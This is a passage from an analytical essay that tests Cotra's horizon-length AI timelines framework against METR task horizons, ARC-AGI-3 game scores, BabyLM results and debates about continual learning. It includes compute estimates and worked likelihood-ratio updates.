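Alexander's retrospective in Astral Codex Ten uses METR's results to narrow Cotra's range of horizons. He rules out horizons of seconds, which AI has already passed. He thinks horizons of years are unlikely to be necessary, because most human projects take less than a year or can be divided into parts that do. He doubts that the average employee of an AI company stays for a year, yet a succession of such employees can do valuable work. He also cites a guess by the AI Futures team that AI could start seriously improving itself once it has a horizon of a few weeks to a few months.

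His argument about long horizons is reasonable, and Cotra's point about dividing work supports it. His argument about short horizons seems to confuse the two kinds of horizon, because Cotra's short horizon anchor is about how a brain-sized model learns, not how long its tasks can be. A model that learned mainly by predicting the next word and can now do a week's work is evidence that models can learn to do long tasks from short data points, which makes this anchor more plausible. Current models do count against the idea that short data points are enough for a model of their size.

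The distinction affects the forecast because moving weight from the medium and long horizons to the short one would make Cotra's median date earlier. The short and medium anchors have medians of 1e31 and 3e34 FLOP, which her 2020 trends reach almost nine years apart. Alexander finds that dropping the extreme anchors and keeping horizons of hours to days hardly changes her median date, because the high and low anchors cancel out.

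### Whether the order of automation favours the framework

AI mastered short tasks before long ones, as the framework implies, but this barely favors the framework because nearly every rival account implies the same order. For example, we would also expect it if mistakes simply accumulate over longer tasks, or if developers have more examples of short tasks to train on.

A more informative comparison holds human working time fixed and varies how easy the result is to judge. Cotra's formula implies that tasks with slow or noisy feedback should be harder to learn even if they take a person no more time. Evidence from 2026 fits this. METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and Faisal reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough, although Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close. The short horizons that Naam found on real work also fit, since real work is harder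 to check than METR's older tasks.

Suppose this pattern has a probability of 90% under the framework and 60% under the view that mistakes accumulate at a constant rate. The second figure is above half because messy work may also offer more chances to make mistakes. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise a reader's credence in the framework from 50% to 60%. But anyone who knows that reinforcement learning needs a reward would have made Cotra's prediction without accepting her formula or any comparison with brains.

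An experiment could distinguish between these views better than METR's chart does. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* proposes taking one concrete task and training models on it with several methods, or with mixtures of rewards that arrive after different delays. The author thought this would be relatively simple but had not done it. If the computation needed rose tenfold for each tenfold increase in delay, even with good curricula and pretrained models, Cotra's long horizons would deserve more weight. If it hardly rose, her formula would be a poor guide to the computation needed to learn long tasks, and developers could learn this with models far smaller than a brain.

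## The prediction that models would not cheaply learn to learn new skills

The only prediction Cotra was willing to make about near-term systems also came from long horizons. In her 2022 revision, *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, she wrote that the framework implied models would not learn to learn new skills with little training compute, and she judged that they had not.

She imagined training a model to learn skills that take a person a long time, such as a hard video game or a new type of mathematics. The model would have to master each skill from scratch and then apply it within a single data point. She expected the horizon to be about as long as a person takes to learn an average skill of that kind, unless someone found a clever trick, so her median was several subjective hours.

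Her formula shows how expensive that would have been. A model of GPT-3's size does about 1.4e12 FLOP per subjective second and, with the constant used earlier, needs about 1.7e12 data points. If each data point is a four-hour lesson, or 14,400 seconds, training takes:

1.4e12 × 14,400 × 1.7e12 ≈ 3e28 FLOP

That is about 100,000 times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. At Cotra's 2020 price it would have cost about $340 billion. If a model had shown this ability by 2022, something in her calculation would have been badly wrong.

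Its absence by 2022 is much weaker evidence, because most people who rejected the framework didn't expect such a model either. If the framework gave a 97% chance that none would appear by 2022 and a rival view gave 85%, the likelihood ratio would be 1.14, which would raise a reader's confidence in the framework from 50% to 53%.

### What Cotra would have accepted as evidence

Cotra said she would have been impressed by a model that, after training on a number of video games, learned to play an unfamiliar one decently with a few hours of experience. She would also have been impressed by a model that performed well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person sees in a lifetime. The language result would suggest that ordinary training can be as efficient as human learning, which would make compute-intensive meta-learning unnecessary.

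She excluded two results that other people had cited. One was that language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as two English sentences with French translations. A bilingual person would see what to do almost immediately. The model also knows both languages already, so it has very little to learn, and the horizon is only the time it takes to read the text.

The other result was EfficientZero, a 2021 program that matched typical human scores on Atari games after two hours of play on each. It learned how a game behaves and then searched ahead for good moves. Cotra thought the two hours should be compared with the time a person needs to work out the basics of a game, such as that the paddle moves left and right and that enemies are deadly. She put that at 15 to 60 seconds. This comparison somewhat favors people, who know about walls and moving objects before they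 ever see an Atari game. But EfficientZero learned each game separately, so it had not learned how to learn games in general.

### Games that no model has seen

Some later agents come close to the games criterion without meeting it. In 2024 Google DeepMind trained an agent called SIMA on many commercial games and found that it did almost as well in an unfamiliar game as an agent trained on that game alone. But its tasks took ten seconds at most. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed, which takes a person many hours. However, the model was probably trained on many of the Pokémon guides that fill the internet.

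ARC-AGI-3 is a much better test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests on general reasoning, released this set of small video games in March 2026. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and acts with a few keys and sometimes a click. The player gets no instructions and has to work out even the aim of the game. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The designers avoided anything resembling existing games. They also checked the games for overlap with each other by testing whether one program could solve two of them with half the code of two separate programs. *Schema* (2026) reports that 25 games are public and 110 are hidden.

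About 500 members of the public set the human baseline, each playing about nine games in a 90-minute session. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among only the people who finished it. It was originally the second-best human result. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this was changed because one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score. An AI that takes more actions than the baseline loses credit quadratically, so if it takes twice as many, it gets about a quarter of the credit for that level.

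The table gives scores on hidden games. The two columns use different harnesses (the software that connects a model to the game).

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
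| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and most of the other scores come from ARC Prize's results. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that with its reasoning kept, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even after it could finish the games.

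The gap between the columns led to a dispute. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher figure to the harness. Under the standard harness, a model can keep notes it chooses to write but loses its private reasoning after each move. The other harness keeps that reasoning and condenses long histories. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings that are open to every customer but rejects software built to beat the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

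The higher scores are the relevant ones for Cotra's criterion. She asked whether a model could learn from a few hours of experience. A human player remembers what they were thinking a move ago, so a model that loses its reasoning every turn is at a disadvantage that has little to do with how efficiently it learns.

Some of the successful systems resemble EfficientZero. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had existing models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. They did not change the models' weights, the numbers set during training. Their score is for the public games, and they reran the games that went badly and kept the better result. Cotra's objection to EfficientZero mostly doesn't apply to these systems, because they also have to discover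 the aim of each game and they lose points if they need more moves than a person.

So models have met the games criterion as she worded it, because they learn unfamiliar video games well in much less than a few hours of play.

### Why ten-minute games are an incomplete test

Cotra's prediction, though, was about skills that take a person hours. A ten-minute game falls within her short horizon band, which runs up to 17 minutes, so her formula never implied a long wait before models could learn such games.

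The model used earlier as a stand-in for Astra has 1e13 FLOP per subjective second, 8e12 data points and a training run of 1e27 FLOP. If every data point is a ten-minute game, the formula gives a requirement of about 5e28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the run is equivalent to 7e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about 15 times the requirement. At Cotra's slower rate, it is equivalent to 5e27, a tenth of the requirement. Four-hour skills need about 1.2e30, which is slightly more than the run provides at the faster rate and more than 200 times what it provides at the slower one.

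The success on ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows that the framework was off by a factor of ten with its original inputs, but correcting its rate of algorithmic progress removes the whole error. Comparing only the headline prediction with the headline score would count the mistake in that rate a second time.

The formula also assumes trillions of separate lessons in how to learn a game, and nobody is likely to have given a model that many. Most of the ability probably came from predicting text and from reinforcement learning on other tasks, which would count against Cotra's expectation that learning to learn would need a large amount of training of its own. But outsiders cannot see how much these models practised on invented games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 used the right colour code for the static puzzles in the series' earlier benchmarks although its prompt had not mentioned the code, which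 is a reason to suspect that it had trained on similar puzzles. Cotra's criterion allows a developer to train on many games, but the amount of that training bears directly on whether the ability took little compute to acquire.

Suppose someone who held Cotra's 2020 view would have given a 20% chance that a model would meet the games criterion by the end of 2026, and someone who expected efficient learning to emerge from scaling would have given 50%. If a model meets the criterion by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.4, and a reader who began at even odds between the two views would then put 29% on Cotra's. The 20% and 50% are guesses, and the 20% should be higher for anyone who also expected algorithms to improve quickly.

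A longer game would be a better test. ARC Prize notes that its games are tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals, and does not claim that a perfect score amounts to AGI. In a 2023 discussion of AI timelines, the researcher Ege Erdil said he would probably move substantially towards shorter timelines if, by 2025, a model could get decent at an unfamiliar first-person shooter after about a subjective hour of play. A developer could run that test with any large game released after a model's training data ends.

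### Language from a lifetime of words

The language criterion depends on what counts as good performance. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which Cotra put at a hundred human lifetimes, so one lifetime is about 3 billion tokens. Google's BERT, released in 2018, trained on 3.3 billion words and did well on the language tests of its day. On a loose reading, BERT had nearly met the criterion four years before Cotra wrote it. She presumably meant something closer to the range of tasks GPT-3 could attempt.

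The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, sets a much tighter limit on training data. Its main track allows 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 13, and a smaller track allows 10 million. In one of its tests, models must pick the grammatical sentence from two nearly identical ones. The first winner, ELC-BERT, got about 85% right, similar to Llama 2, a Meta model trained on two trillion tokens. When several people vote on each pair, they pick the expected sentence about 96% of the time.

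So a model can learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, though it may need many passes through them. The organisers of the 2024 contest found that entries trained with more computation tended to score higher, and from 2025 the rules allowed at most ten passes through the text.

Grammar is a small part of what people learn from language, and no model trained on only a lifetime's worth of words can write software or pass professional exams. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens already amounted to nearly 500 lifetimes' worth. Cotra's prediction has held for these skills. But while text was plentiful, developers had little reason to train on less of it, so the amount they used doesn't show how much is needed.

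### Learning on the job

Continual learning, in which a system keeps improving from experience after its training ends, is closer to what Cotra had in mind than ten-minute games are. A new employee may take months to become useful. Writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2025, its host Dwarkesh Patel argued that the lack of this ability was a main reason large companies were not using language models to transform their work. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for his own production work and found it hard to get the models to work as a person normally would.

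In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel gave the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a standard image classification problem and easy to train for. Patel answered that most jobs are full of skills specific to one company or situation, and that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each skill.

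Developers can partly substitute for updating a model's weights by letting it keep and consult a long record. This works very well on ARC-AGI-3. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, an agent that kept one growing conversation per game scored 100% on the public games in July 2026, while an agent that carried continually updated weights from game to game scored 63.1% in May. Both scores are self-reported and the agents differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better. It does show that a system can learn these games without updating its weights.

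It is unclear whether notes can replace months of experience. A ten-minute game fits easily into a model's working memory, and much of what an experienced employee knows was never written down. None of the results above measures how quickly a model learns a skill that takes a person weeks. Cotra's prediction is still unresolved for skills that take a person several hours or weeks to learn.

### Why less now depends on the answer

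This uncertainty would have mattered a lot in 2020, but it matters less if, as Cotra argued in 2022, automating AI research is enough for TAI and doesn't require efficient learning.

TAI arrives by whichever route opens first. Suppose a forecaster expects automated research to lead to TAI in 2040, and expects the route through compute-intensive meta-learning to take until 2050. Confirming that meta-learning requires a lot of compute leaves the date at 2040. If someone finds a way to do it with little compute and that route opens in 2032, TAI arrives eight years earlier than forecast. In 2020, when Cotra gave much less weight to the research route, the same confirmation would have supported a date near 2050.

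Events since then support her change of mind. According to METR, AI has already roughly doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, although nobody has shown that models can cheaply learn skills that take people weeks to learn. But Patel's argument still matters for anyone who defines TAI by economic growth, as Cotra did in 2020. Faster AI research does not by itself automate jobs that depend on local knowledge. For the economy to grow ten times faster, either the automated researchers must produce systems that can learn those jobs, or developers must train a model for each one.
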